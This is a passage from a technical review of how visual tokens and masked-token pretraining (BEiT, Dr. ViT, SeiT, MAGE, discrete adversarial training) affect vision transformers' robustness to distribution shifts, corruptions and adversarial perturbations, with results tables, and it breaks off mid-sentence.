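BEiT-Base looks more like this weaker case. Its linear probe reaches only 56.7% on ImageNet, the same figure that *Stare at What You See* (2022) lists for SimMIM, which predicts pixels. A frozen BEiT would almost certainly do worse than a fine-tuned one on a mild shift such as ImageNet-V2, where a fine-tuned MAE of the same size reaches 73.1%. Fine-tuning might still lower BEiT's effective robustness, but it would raise its accuracy on such images.

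The theory also assumes that the pretrained features suit both the training images and the shifted ones. Kumar and colleagues note that this assumption can hold when pretraining covers both kinds of image. CLIP learned from a huge collection of web images, which plausibly includes many drawings and paintings. BEiT's standard pretraining used only ImageNet's photographs, so there is less reason to think it learned features that work on sketches, which fine-tuning could then distort.

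If fine-tuning on pixels destroys robustness that came from predicting tokens, the effect should be easier to detect in BEiT v2 than in BEiT, because the linear probe that Peng and colleagues trained on BEiT v2 is about as accurate as the one on CLIP in the table above. A test would still have to separate CLIP's contribution from that of the tokens.

### Averaging the weights before and after

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found that much of the robustness lost in fine-tuning can be recovered afterwards. CLIP can classify images without any fine-tuning by comparing each image with captions such as "a photo of a dog", which is known as zero-shot classification. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then averaged every weight with its earlier value:

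θ = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

These are their results for a Large CLIP model with α = 0.5:

| Test set | Before fine-tuning | After | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |

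Fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost 10 points on ImageNet and lowered it by 12 on ImageNet-A. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning produced a model that beat both on every test set. This is surprising, because averaging two separately trained networks usually gives one that is no better than chance. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that averaging works here because fine-tuning stays in a region where error remains low along the path between the old and new weights.

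The benefit was smaller for a Huge ViT that Google had pretrained on 300 million labelled images. It gained 2.2 points on the shifted sets compared with its fine-tuned version, whereas the CLIP model above gained 8.3 on average. The CLIP result is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much robustness BEiT might lose.

Wortsman and colleagues could average in this way because CLIP can classify images before fine-tuning, which BEiT cannot do. For models pretrained on ImageNet without captions, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) instead averages a linear-probed model with one that was linear-probed and then fine-tuned. The same procedure would work for BEiT, and a large gain on shifted images would suggest that fine-tuning had discarded something useful.

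Other remedies change the fine-tuning itself. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tunes CLIP on masked images and reports higher accuracy on shifted test sets than ordinary fine-tuning, even when the ordinary version also trains the model to imitate a weight-averaged one. All these methods give the network pixels and no tokens. Training on pixels may therefore reduce robustness, but how much depends heavily on the training method.

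### Layer-wise learning-rate decay

BEiT's own fine-tuning recipe includes a possible safeguard, the smaller learning rates that Bao and colleagues give to lower layers. For layer l of L, the rate is

η_l = η_L · d^(L − l)

with d = 0.65 in the Base model. If the top layer's rate is 100%, layer 9 learns at 27%, layer 6 at 7.5% and layer 1 at 0.9%. The Large model uses d = 0.75, but because it has 24 layers its lowest one learns at only 0.13% of the top rate. It also trains for 50 epochs instead of 100.

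The usual reason for giving early layers smaller learning rates is that they learn general features that suit many tasks, while later layers need to adapt to the new task. If token prediction gave BEiT's early layers useful features, small learning rates should help preserve them. Kumar and colleagues list the effect of using different learning rates across layers as an open question for their theory.

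Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, tested a related idea by freezing only the first layer. In a ViT this is the matrix that turns patches into vectors, which holds about 0.7% of the weights and produces what Mao and colleagues call pixel tokens. Across seven pretrained models and five datasets, average accuracy on shifted images was:

| Optimizer | All layers trained | First layer frozen |
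|---|---|---|
| SGD | 72.0% | 76.7% |
| AdamW | 76.0% | 76.5% |

SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, and in modern ViTs the gradients are much larger in the first layer than elsewhere, so SGD can overtrain that layer. AdamW largely avoids this problem because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient. BEiT's fine-tuning recipe uses an Adam-type optimizer and a very low learning rate for the early layers, so overtraining the first layer is probably not BEiT's main weakness.

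Giving lower layers smaller learning rates has limits as a safeguard. Bao and colleagues tried peak learning rates from 0.002 to 0.005 when fine-tuning BEiT. If the top layer gets the full rate, the lowest layer's peak is roughly 2 to 4 × 10⁻⁵. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a Base-size CLIP model, raising the rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ raised accuracy on ImageNet by 5 points but lowered it on shifted images by 8. The models and training settings differ, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but even BEiT's slowest layer may be learning about as fast as the whole CLIP model that lost much of its robustness.

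Decay also protects the last layers least. These layers specialise most in predicting tokens, and they are where Huang and colleagues found the largest deviations in MAE's features under attack. Well-preserved early layers pass fine detail upwards as before instead of filtering it out, so the later layers can still learn from it.

Clean accuracy doesn't show whether a fine-tuning schedule has harmed robustness. In one comparison by Wortsman and colleagues, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points, but accuracy on shifted images differed by as much as 8 points. This is a further reason to distrust robustness comparisons between BEiT and MAE models fine-tuned with different recipes.

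### What survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning does not erase everything a model learned in pretraining, since models with the same design and the same labelled data still end up differing in robustness. He and colleagues report that a Huge ViT scored 68.2% on ImageNet-A after MAE pretraining and fine-tuning, compared with 33.1% for one trained only on labels. Part of that gap reflects the pretrained model's better accuracy in general.

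*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024) reports an experiment in which a new network learned from MAE's attention maps without inheriting its features. The new network matched a fine-tuned MAE on ordinary ImageNet images but scored lower on all four distribution-shifted test sets. Evidently, MAE's features contribute some robustness that survives fine-tuning.

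There is a similar hint for adversarial perturbations. In their PeCo paper, Dong and colleagues attacked fine-tuned models and found that BEiT and PeCo were more robust than a supervised ViT, while MAE was less robust. Huang and colleagues later found a smaller gap between BEiT and the supervised model, but BEiT was again more robust than MAE. The choice of pretraining target therefore seems to affect robustness even after fine-tuning on pixels, though these results don't show how large the effect was before fine-tuning.

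Looking for changes in the features may not settle the question either. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a supervised Base-size ViT before and after fine-tuning on images damaged by Gaussian blur or noise. The paper calls this adversarial fine-tuning, although it did not use computed attacks. Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but barely changed accuracy on noisy or undamaged images. Fine-tuning on noise likewise did little to improve accuracy on blurred images.

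To see what fine-tuning had changed inside the models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the second-to-last layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned list. They measured how similar these features were for a clean image and its blurred copy, and the spread of similarities was nearly identical before and after fine-tuning. But when they applied the final classifier to the summary vector at each layer, the correct class appeared at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned models.

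Robustness can thus change by ten points while one measure of feature stability barely changes. The comparison used patch features, while the classifier uses the summary vector, so it may have missed the relevant change. It also involved far less training than BEiT receives, with 10,000 images for at most 10 epochs instead of over a million images for 100. Still, the result suggests that BEiT could become less robust in fine-tuning even if its token-trained features looked intact, because later layers or the classifier had begun to use them differently.

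### Keeping the tokens

Engineers could keep BEiT's tokens during fine-tuning in two ways, and the two would test different claims. One is to continue predicting them alongside the labels:

loss = label error + λ · token error

where λ sets the weight of the token task. This preserves the training signal that BEiT normally loses. The transformer would still receive raw pixels, however, and could still use fragile detail to predict the labels.

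The other option is to feed the tokens into the transformer, as Mao and colleagues do. Small pixel changes often leave the tokens unchanged, and BEiT never took them as input, even in pretraining. Mao and colleagues train their transformer from scratch with token inputs, so its robustness is evidence about the effect of those inputs, not about what BEiT loses from discarding its tokenizer. A pretrained BEiT would also have to learn to use token inputs.

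### The missing experiment

No published study appears to compare a frozen BEiT with a fine-tuned one on shifted images, or to fine-tune the same BEiT encoder with and without its tokens. Both comparisons could be made with existing methods.

The first experiment could fine-tune the matched pair of MAE models, one pretrained to predict tokens and the other normalised pixels. Each would start from a linear probe, and the experimenters would save the weights at intervals and test them on shifted and attacked images. If Mao and colleagues are right, the token-trained model should start out more robust than expected from its clean accuracy, and lose that advantage as training continues. If it has no such advantage at the start, fine-tuning cannot have removed it.

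The second experiment could fine-tune copies of one BEiT checkpoint on labels alone, on labels plus DALL-E's tokens, and on labels plus tokens from El-Nouby and colleagues' random vocabulary. If the random vocabulary helped as much as DALL-E's tokens, the benefit might come simply from having a second task during fine-tuning.

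## What happens when the tokens stay in the model?

Feeding visual tokens to a vision transformer, either instead of pixels or alongside them, makes it much better at recognising drawings and hardly changes its accuracy on ordinary photographs. But when tokens are the only input, the model gets worse at recognising small objects. The main evidence comes from Dr. ViT ("Dr." is short for "discrete representation"), which Mao and colleagues built and contrasted with BEiT. Dr. ViT never predicts tokens, so its results apply only to using them as input.

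### How Dr. ViT combines tokens and pixels

The Base model processes a 224 by 224 image in five steps:

1. A VQGAN encoder, already trained on ImageNet without labels, assigns each of the 196 patches a token from a codebook of 1,024 entries.
2. The model looks up the codebook vector for each token, which has 256 numbers.
3. A learned matrix compresses the patch's 768 pixel values to only 32 numbers.
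4. The model joins the two lists end to end and fills the other 480 places in the transformer's input vector with zeros.
5. It adds the position vectors, and an ordinary ViT does the rest.

The input for patch i is therefore

h_i = [V(z_i); E x_i; 0] + p_i

where z_i is the token, V(z_i) its codebook vector, x_i the pixel values, E the compressing matrix and p_i the position vector.

The transformer starts from random weights and trains on ImageNet's labels for 300 epochs. The VQGAN encoder stays frozen, so this training cannot change which token a patch receives, but it does update the codebook vector that the transformer receives for each token. Training the encoder along with everything else worked much worse.

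Mao and colleagues also trained a version that receives only tokens instead of pixels. Each token is one of 1,024 entries, so it carries at most 10 bits. This version therefore classifies a photograph from 196 tokens containing at most 1,960 bits, or 245 bytes, compared with about 150,000 bytes for the pixels.

### Results on shifted images

All three Base models below had the same training data and the same image alterations during training.

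| Test set | Pixels only | Both inputs | Tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.73% | 79.48% | 78.67% |
| ImageNet-R | 38.15% | 44.77% | 48.82% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 28.60% | 34.59% | 39.10% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 10.39% | 19.38% | 22.19% |
| ObjectNet | 28.71% | 30.55% | 30.27% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 67.34% | 68.05% | 66.52% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.92% | 17.20% | 14.77% |
| ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | 53.51 | 46.22 | 55.21 |

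The tokens-only model scores more than 10 points higher than the pixel model on renditions, sketches and stylized images. The two models have almost the same clean accuracy, so that can't explain the gap, although it could explain most of BEiT v2's lead over MAE. This is the clearest gain in effective robustness from visual tokens so far.

It is also large compared with what masked pretraining achieves. A network trained from scratch on tokens does about as well on renditions as the fine-tuned Base-size MAE models and better on sketches, despite being more than four points less accurate on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-A, however, its score is less than half theirs.

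The pattern is different on corrupted images, where only the model with both inputs improves on the pixel model, lowering mCE by 7 points. The tokens-only model has a slightly higher mCE than the pixel model, which suggests that fine pixel detail isn't the main source of errors on these images. The model with both inputs gains most on images seen as if through frosted glass, where the error falls from 73.4 to 57.4, and least on fog, where it falls from 35.2 to 34.1. Both inputs may be needed because damage sometimes changes a token, and the transformer can then also use the 32 pixel numbers.

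The effect on corruption robustness also depends on the training recipe. When Mao and colleagues repeated the comparison with an older ViT recipe that alters the training images less, tokens alone lowered mCE from 88.7 to 74.8. Tokens therefore seem to provide some of the same protection against corruption as strong image alterations. On renditions and sketches, they add 9 to 11 points with either recipe.

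### What the tokens lose

The images that Mao and colleagues decoded from the tokens help explain the losses on ImageNet-A. The overall shape of most objects survived, but text, human faces, parallel lines, and small objects or parts often didn't. The decoder fills the gaps with invented texture. In one example it removes the BMW logo from a wheel, which is harmless if the correct label is "wheel". In another it loses the small whales that are the subject of the photograph.

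Objects in ImageNet-A tend to be much smaller than in ordinary ImageNet photographs. An object 30 pixels across covers the area of about four patches, so only a few tokens represent it, and if those are wrong, the rest of the image can't make up for them. The decoder handles animal faces but has trouble with human ones, and Mao and colleagues suspect this is because ImageNet contains too few human faces.

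This is why Dr. ViT normally keeps some pixel information. Mao and colleagues varied how many pixel numbers the model receives for each patch:

| Pixel numbers per patch | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tokens only) | 78.7% | 48.8% | 14.8% | 55.2 |
| 8 | 79.1% | 46.1% | 15.2% | 48.4 |
| 32 | 79.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 46.2 |
| 64 | 79.7% | 44.0% | 17.5% | 46.1 |
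| 128 | 80.0% | 42.0% | 17.8% | 49.6 |

A pixel channel of eight numbers per patch lowers corruption error by 7 points. As the channel widens, the model gets better at ordinary photographs and ImageNet-A but steadily worse at renditions. The transformer evidently uses the added fine detail, which makes it less accurate on drawings. Even with 128 numbers per patch, the model stays almost 4 points ahead of the pixel model on ImageNet-R.

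### With more training data

Mao and colleagues also trained Dr. ViT and its tokenizer on the larger ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned Dr. ViT on ImageNet at 384 by 384 pixels. Their results on ImageNet-A contradict their claim that this model "consistently improves the baseline ViT-B model across all robustness benchmarks".

| Input | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
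| Pixels only | 84.20% | 51.23% | 37.83% | 46.59% | 49.62 |
| Both inputs | 84.43% | 54.64% | 41.91% | 44.97% | 38.74 |
| Tokens only | 83.40% | 55.26% | 44.72% | 36.64% | 45.86 |
| Tokens only, tokenizer trained on ImageNet | 83.32% | 51.56% | 41.10% | 33.51% | 55.31 |

ImageNet-A accuracy fell by 1.6 points with both inputs and by 10 points with tokens only. A version with both inputs reached 52.64% at 512 by 512 pixels, where small objects cover more patches, but there is no pixel model at that resolution to compare it with.

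The advantage on renditions also shrank, from 10.7 points to 4.0 for the tokens-only model. Some of this is expected, since a pixel model that learns from more varied images has less to gain. The last row gives more reason to doubt that discreteness itself makes a model robust. When the tokenizer was trained only on ImageNet, the tokens-only model scored no better than the pixel model on renditions, with the two within a few tenths of a point, and had a higher corruption error. It kept only a 3-point lead on sketches. At this scale, much of the benefit depends on how many images the tokenizer was trained on.

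### Is quantization responsible?

Dr. ViT adds a convolutional encoder, that encoder's earlier training, extra weights, and quantization together. Mao and colleagues ran controls for most of these.

The most direct experiment replaced the tokens with continuous features from a convolutional network of the same design as the VQGAN encoder, at six widths from 64 to 640. The best ImageNet-R accuracy was 35.0% and the best mCE was 57.6, both worse than the pixel model's 38.2% and 53.5. Putting a convolutional network in front of a ViT therefore doesn't produce the gain by itself. A hybrid ViT that takes its input from a ResNet-50 also did poorly, with 33.0% on ImageNet-R.

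This comes close to isolating the effect of quantization but may not do so fully. Mao and colleagues describe the continuous features as "global", so these features may not be the vectors that the VQGAN encoder produces for each patch just before quantization. Feeding in those vectors, from the same trained encoder, would be a stricter test.

Extra weights don't seem to explain the gain. The VQGAN encoder has 23.7 million weights, so a Small ViT with tokens has about 46 million, the same as a hybrid Small ViT. With both inputs, the token model scored 39.0% on ImageNet-R, compared with 34.0% for the hybrid and 38.2% for an ordinary Base ViT, which has 86 million weights.

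Most of the benefit does not need the perceptual loss used to train VQGAN. That loss relies on a trained network, and the tokens might have passed on some of what that network had learned. But tokens from a plain VQ-VAE, trained without the loss, still gave 46.2% on ImageNet-R and 35.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, roughly 8 and 7 points above the pixel model. The VQ-VAE's mCE of 52.2 was also better than the VQGAN's.

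Codebook size made little difference. Mao and colleagues used a smaller encoder for this comparison:

| Codebook entries | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.6% | 45.9% | 22.0% | 58.6 |
| 4,096 | 77.3% | 47.0% | 21.3% | 57.3 |
| 8,192 | 77.0% | 46.6% | 20.9% | 57.9 |

The coarsest codebook does best only on stylized images, where it leads by a point. However, the range of codebook sizes is narrow, since going from 1,024 entries to 8,192 adds just 3 bits per token. Encoder quality mattered more. With 1,024 entries, the full-size encoder scored 3 points higher than the small one on ImageNet-R and 4 points higher on ImageNet-A.

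### Shape and arrangement

Mao and colleagues think tokens help because no single token contains enough information to identify an object, so the transformer has to learn how the parts fit together. They tested this by removing the position vectors, which leaves the transformer with an unordered collection of patches.

| Model | ImageNet, with positions | ImageNet, without | ImageNet-R, with positions | ImageNet-R, without |
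|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 78.7% | 76.5% | 38.2% | 28.3% |
| Hybrid with ResNet-50 | 74.9% | 75.1% | 33.0% | 33.1% |
| Both inputs | 79.5% | 56.3% | 44.8% | 17.2% |
| Tokens only | 78.7% | 16.3% | 48.8% | 2.0% |

An ordinary ViT can apparently recognise most ImageNet photographs from unordered patches. The tokens-only model fails almost completely without positions, so it must depend on how the patches are arranged. This doesn't show that arrangement makes it robust, because any model with so little information in each patch would need their positions, whether or not it generalised well to drawings.

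The shape-bias test supports their explanation more directly. Dr. ViT's shape bias was 62%, compared with 42% for an ordinary ViT, 20% for a ResNet-50 and 96% for people. With continuous convolutional features instead of tokens, it was only about 30%. The test uses just 1,280 images, but the differences are large and agree with the results on sketches. Despite its stronger preference for shape, the tokens-only model is still far from reliable on stylized images, classifying only 22% of them correctly.

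### Using tokens only in the training images

Tokens can also take part in labelled training without becoming part of the finished model. A different group, Xiaofeng Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, used a VQGAN to build difficult training images for an ordinary classifier. Write Q(x) for the image that the VQGAN reconstructs from the tokens of x. Each training step then goes as follows:

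1. Reconstruct the training image, x̂ = Q(x).
2. Compute how the classifier's error depends on the pixels of x̂, and set δ = α ∇J(θ, x̂, y), with α = 0.1.
3. Add δ to the original image and reconstruct the result, x_adv = Q(x + δ).
4. Train the classifier on x_adv with the correct label.

Computing the exact slope in step 2 would require working back through the VQGAN's decoder and encoder, which would more than triple the memory and computation. Xiaofeng Mao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that x̂ is nearly the same as x. Training still takes 3.5 times as much computation as usual, compared with 11 times for adversarial training with ten attack steps.

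Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the perturbation δ has no size limit, but it affects the classifier's input only if it changes some tokens. With α = 0.1, about 3.8% of the tokens change, so the altered image still looks plausible. After training, the VQGAN is removed and the classifier takes raw pixels.

The results below are for a Base ViT trained with labels and a Huge ViT pretrained with MAE. DAT stands for discrete adversarial training.

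| Test | Base ViT | Base ViT with DAT | Huge MAE | Huge MAE with DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.9% | 81.5% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| FGSM attack | 44.3% | 51.8% | 60.2% | 63.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 19.0% | 30.2% | 68.2% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 39.5% | 47.3% | 64.1% | 65.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 29.2% | 34.8% | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 16.6% | 23.1% | 26.4% | 32.8% |
| mCE (lower is better) | 54.5 | 44.7 | 33.9 | 31.4 |

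The Base model improves on every test without losing clean accuracy, which ordinary adversarial training nearly always reduces. It gains 11 points on ImageNet-A, where Dr. ViT gained almost nothing. The MAE model gains 6 points on stylized images and mostly 1 to 3 on the other tests. It was pretrained to predict pixels and did not receive tokens until fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned network can evidently gain robustness from tokens without having learned to predict them.

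The word "adversarial" in the method's name may claim too much, judging by the ablations on a ResNet-50:

| Training images | ImageNet | FGSM attack | ImageNet-R | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 12.2% | 36.2% | 76.7 |
| Reconstructed from tokens | 76.4% | 23.9% | 38.4% | 76.3 |
| 3.8% of tokens replaced at random | 76.5% | 29.0% | 40.2% | 74.7 |
| 3.8% of tokens changed by the attack | 76.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% | 74.2 |

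Xiaofeng Mao and colleagues conclude that random replacement can't match the attack. It still gives about 70% of the attack's gain on ImageNet-R, nearly 80% of its gain in mCE and 90% of its gain under FGSM. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on images with some wrong tokens, however those tokens were chosen. DALL-E's tokenizer was nearly as good as the VQGAN for robustness, with 40.1% on ImageNet-R and an mCE of 74.3, but clean accuracy fell to 75.2%.

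Another test bears on whether a finished model needs its tokenizer. The Base ViT trained with DAT classified test images that had first been passed through the VQGAN. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 51.8% to 61.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 81.5% to 80.1%, ImageNet-A accuracy fell from 30.2% to 22.4%, and mCE worsened from 44.7 to 48.4. Results on renditions and sketches hardly changed.

At least for this classifier, the advantage on drawings came from what it had learned during training, and it kept that advantage on raw pixels. This is evidence that a model can stay robust after its tokenizer is removed. But DAT uses tokens throughout labelled training, whereas BEiT stops using them before labelled training begins.

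The higher score under FGSM is less reliable evidence of robustness, because quantization leaves no true gradient for the attack to follow and may have weakened it. Xiaofeng Mao and colleagues ran AutoAttack at budgets of up to 1/255 and found that DAT improved robustness there too, but those tests don't show what keeping the VQGAN would add.

They also attacked Dr. ViT with FGSM, and the version with both inputs scored 45.8%, compared with 44.3% for the ordinary Base ViT in the table. The tokens therefore helped little against even a weak attack, though they added 5 to 7 points on renditions and sketches. Dr. ViT's pixel channel may be partly responsible, since a small change to the pixels still produces a proportional change in those 32 numbers.

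### Training on stored tokens

*SeiT* (Song Park, Chun and colleagues, 2023) kept tokens in the model to save disk space. The researchers converted ImageNet to tokens once, using the ViT-VQGAN tokenizer, and then trained without the photographs. Each image becomes a 32 by 32 grid of tokens. Only 391 of the codebook's 8,192 entries occur in ImageNet's training images, and the dataset shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 1.4. A Base ViT trained on the tokens reaches 74.0% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for one trained on pixels.

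That loss of 8 points is much larger than Dr. ViT's, which was practically zero. An important difference is that Dr. ViT's tokenizer runs during training, so Mao and colleagues can distort a photograph's colours or rotate it before computing its tokens. Each photograph therefore yields many different grids, whereas SeiT has only the stored grid.

The robustness tests used Small models, including a pixel model with similarly limited image alterations (cropping, and pasting parts of one image into another).

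| Model | Clean | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, strong alterations | 79.9% | 75.1% | 73.4% | 28.8% | 29.9% |
| Pixels, weak alterations | 78.0% | 64.7% | 66.8% | 20.8% | 18.1% |
| Tokens (SeiT) | 74.0% | 60.8% | 65.3% | 26.0% | 23.0% |

(The token model's clean accuracy is probably 73.5%, the figure given elsewhere for the Small model, because only that number reproduces the percentage drops that Song Park and colleagues report.)

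On both renditions and sketches, the token model is 5 points better than the pixel model trained with weak image alterations, despite being 4 points worse on clean images. This agrees with the Dr. ViT results, which came from a different research group using a different tokenizer. Under noise, the two models lose about the same share of their accuracy, which again suggests that tokens help more with drawings than with damaged pixels. The pixel model trained with strong alterations beats the token model on every test, so a good set of image alterations helps more than stored tokens.

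SeiT also kept nearly all its accuracy under attack. As the attack budget rose from 0 to 8, the strongest setting tried, its accuracy went from 73.98% to 73.95%, while an ordinary ViT fell to 2.8%. Song Park and colleagues warn that quantization may have hidden the gradients that the attack needs. They used the two PGD-type attacks from AutoAttack, with an approximate gradient copied across the quantization step. They did not use Square Attack, which needs no gradients and would have been a better check. When they left out quantization and attacked the model through the encoder's continuous output, accuracy didn't fall at all. A normal network without quantization should be easy to attack, so a failed attack is a more likely explanation than a robust model.

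### Predicting tokens and keeping them

None of these token-input models had learned by predicting masked tokens. Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) added that step in *SeiT++*. They hide at least 40% of an image's stored tokens, encode the rest, and train a decoder to predict the hidden ones. They then fine-tune the encoder on labelled tokens. The method is close to BEiT with tokens instead of pixels as the input, in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

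SeiT++ also introduces better ways to alter stored images. Reversing a token grid doesn't produce a mirror image, because the content of each token still faces the original way. A small network converts the tokens into a form in which flips, crops and rotations work properly, then converts them back. Another procedure changes colours by shifting the mean and spread of each channel in the codebook vectors. The supplement to *SeiT++* compares the new method with decoding each image to pixels, altering it and encoding it again. On a 100-class subset, decoding and re-encoding took 49 hours of processor time and gave 80.1% accuracy, while the new method took 6.4 hours and gave 81.4%.

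For a Base ViT on the full ImageNet, masked pretraining and the new alterations both improved clean accuracy:

| Training on stored tokens | No masked pretraining | Masked pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| SeiT's alterations | 74.0% | 75.1% |
| SeiT++'s alterations | 75.5% | 77.8% |

The robustness results cover only the left-hand column:

| Alterations, no masked pretraining | Noise | Blur | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
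|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeiT | 50.7% | 62.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% | 15.7% |
| SeiT++ | 58.6% | 66.8% | 30.2% | 27.7% | 18.3% |

Lee and colleagues left out masked pretraining to measure the effect of the alterations alone. The gains of 3 to 8 points are larger than the 1.5-point gain in clean accuracy, and they fit SeiT's finding that image alterations matter a great deal. They do not show whether predicting tokens makes a model more robust when the tokens stay in the model.

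*MAGE* (2022) describes another model that uses tokens as both input and target. It was designed to generate images as well as classify them, and it keeps the tokens in fine-tuning. Its linear probe reached 74.7% on ImageNet with a Base ViT, compared with 56.7% for BEiT. The probe fell to 49.5% when the network received the tokenizer's continuous features instead of quantized tokens. Neighbouring features describe overlapping parts of the image, so the network could predict the hidden ones too easily. This is a reason to quantize during masked pretraining, but it is unrelated to robustness.

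Fine-tuned accuracy was lower than BEiT's, at 82.5% compared with 83.2%. The paper suggests that working on tokens makes the model "likely to be more robust to domain shift", and supports this with good results on other datasets with 25 labelled images per class. But those results came from training a new classifier for each dataset, whereas models are tested on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch without further training.

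*MAGE* provides the two models that a proper test would need, both of which keep their tokens. A Base ViT trained from scratch on the same kind of tokens reached 80.7% clean accuracy, 1.8 points less than the one pretrained by predicting them. If the pretrained model's lead on renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A were larger than that 1.8-point difference would predict, token prediction would be improving robustness beyond what the gain in clean accuracy explains.

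## How stable are the tokens themselves under small pixel changes?

Visual tokens are not invariant to small pixel changes. Faint random noise changes a good share of them, and a perturbation designed to change tokens can change nearly all of them. The claim by Mao and colleagues that the tokens are invariant is therefore false as stated. It is more accurate to say that the new token often represents much the same content as the old one, so many token changes do no harm.

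### Cells and borders

The vectors nearest to one codebook entry form a cell, and they all get the same token. Take two entries, a = (0, 0) and b = (4, 0). The border between their cells is the line where the first coordinate equals 2. Suppose the encoder turns a patch into z = (1.5, 1). This lies 1.80 from a and 2.69 from b, so the patch gets token a. Its distance from the border is

(‖z − b‖² − ‖z − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖) = (7.25 − 3.25) / 8 = 0.5

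Suppose a pixel change moves z by 0.6. If z moves up, it reaches (1.5, 1.6) and keeps token a. If it moves right, it reaches (2.1, 1), which is 2.33 from a and 2.15 from b, so the token becomes b. Only about 19% of directions lead across the border, but an attacker can pick one of them.

The attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the number of dimensions. VQGAN's codebook vectors have 256 numbers, and in that many dimensions a random movement typically has only a sixteenth of its length along any given direction. But a codebook with thousands of entries also puts many borders around each vector, and random noise only has to cross one of them to change the token. So we can't tell from geometry alone how often ordinary noise changes a token.

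### Noise, blur and compression

Two groups have added random noise to images and counted how many tokens changed. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilize the Latent Space for Image Autoregressive Modeling*, compared VQGAN's tokens with k-means clusters of DINOv2's features. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenize Image as a Set*, compared VQGAN with TiTok, which compresses an image into a short sequence of tokens, and with their own tokenizer, TokenSet. Both groups give the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio. At 20 decibels (dB) the noise has a tenth of the image's amplitude, and at 40 dB a hundredth.

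| Share of tokens changed | 30 dB | 20 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN (Zhu and colleagues) | 19% | 49% | 81% |
| Clusters of DINOv2 features (Zhu and colleagues) | 11% | 26% | 46% |
| VQGAN (Geng and colleagues) | 63% | 89% | 98% |
| TiTok, 128 tokens (Geng and colleagues) | 45% | 79% | 96% |
| TokenSet, 128 tokens (Geng and colleagues) | 32% | 62% | 87% |

The two VQGAN rows differ so much that the groups must have used different versions of the tokenizer or scaled the noise differently. Comparisons are therefore meaningful mainly within one group's results. Geng and colleagues found that 31% of VQGAN's tokens changed even at 40 dB, where the noise amounts to roughly one brightness step.

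The DINOv2 clusters are more stable than VQGAN's tokens. A plausible reason is that VQGAN's encoder has to preserve detail for its decoder, whereas DINOv2 doesn't have to reconstruct images. Counting changed tokens doesn't measure how different the new tokens are. Zhu and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.91 between the clean and noisy representations even though 49% of VQGAN's tokens had changed.

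Research on watermarks supplies figures for blur and compression. Some image generators produce a picture by choosing tokens one after another, and a watermark can bias those choices in a pattern that a detector later looks for. The detector must recover the tokens from the finished picture. Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, generated 1,000 images with a VQGAN-based model and tokenized them again:

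| Change before re-tokenizing | Tokens that match the originals |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| JPEG compression, quality 25 | 31% |
| Blur | 26% |
| Random noise | 17% |
| Brightness doubled | 11% |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 2% |
| Mirror image | 1% |

A third of the tokens change when a picture is decoded and re-encoded without any edits, because the two steps do not exactly undo each other. For text from a language model, 99.5% of the tokens matched. The mismatches in the last two rows are not really failures, since rotating or flipping a picture moves its content to other patches. But the low match under JPEG compression and blur is hard to reconcile with the idea that tokens ignore fine detail.

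The count also depends on how fine the vocabulary is, since a tokenizer with billions of entries would change tokens constantly and one with a single entry never would. *BitMark* (2025) reports an extreme case for Infinity, a generator whose tokens are strings of bits. After decoding and re-encoding, only 2.4% of the tokens matched, but 77% of the bits did. Two unrelated strings would agree on about half their bits, so the bits are only moderately stable, though far more stable than the token count suggests.

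### Perturbations that move the features

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues attacked tokenizers deliberately in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*. Their attack uses no labels and needs only the tokenizer's encoder. It looks for the permitted change δ that moves the encoder's outputs as far as possible:

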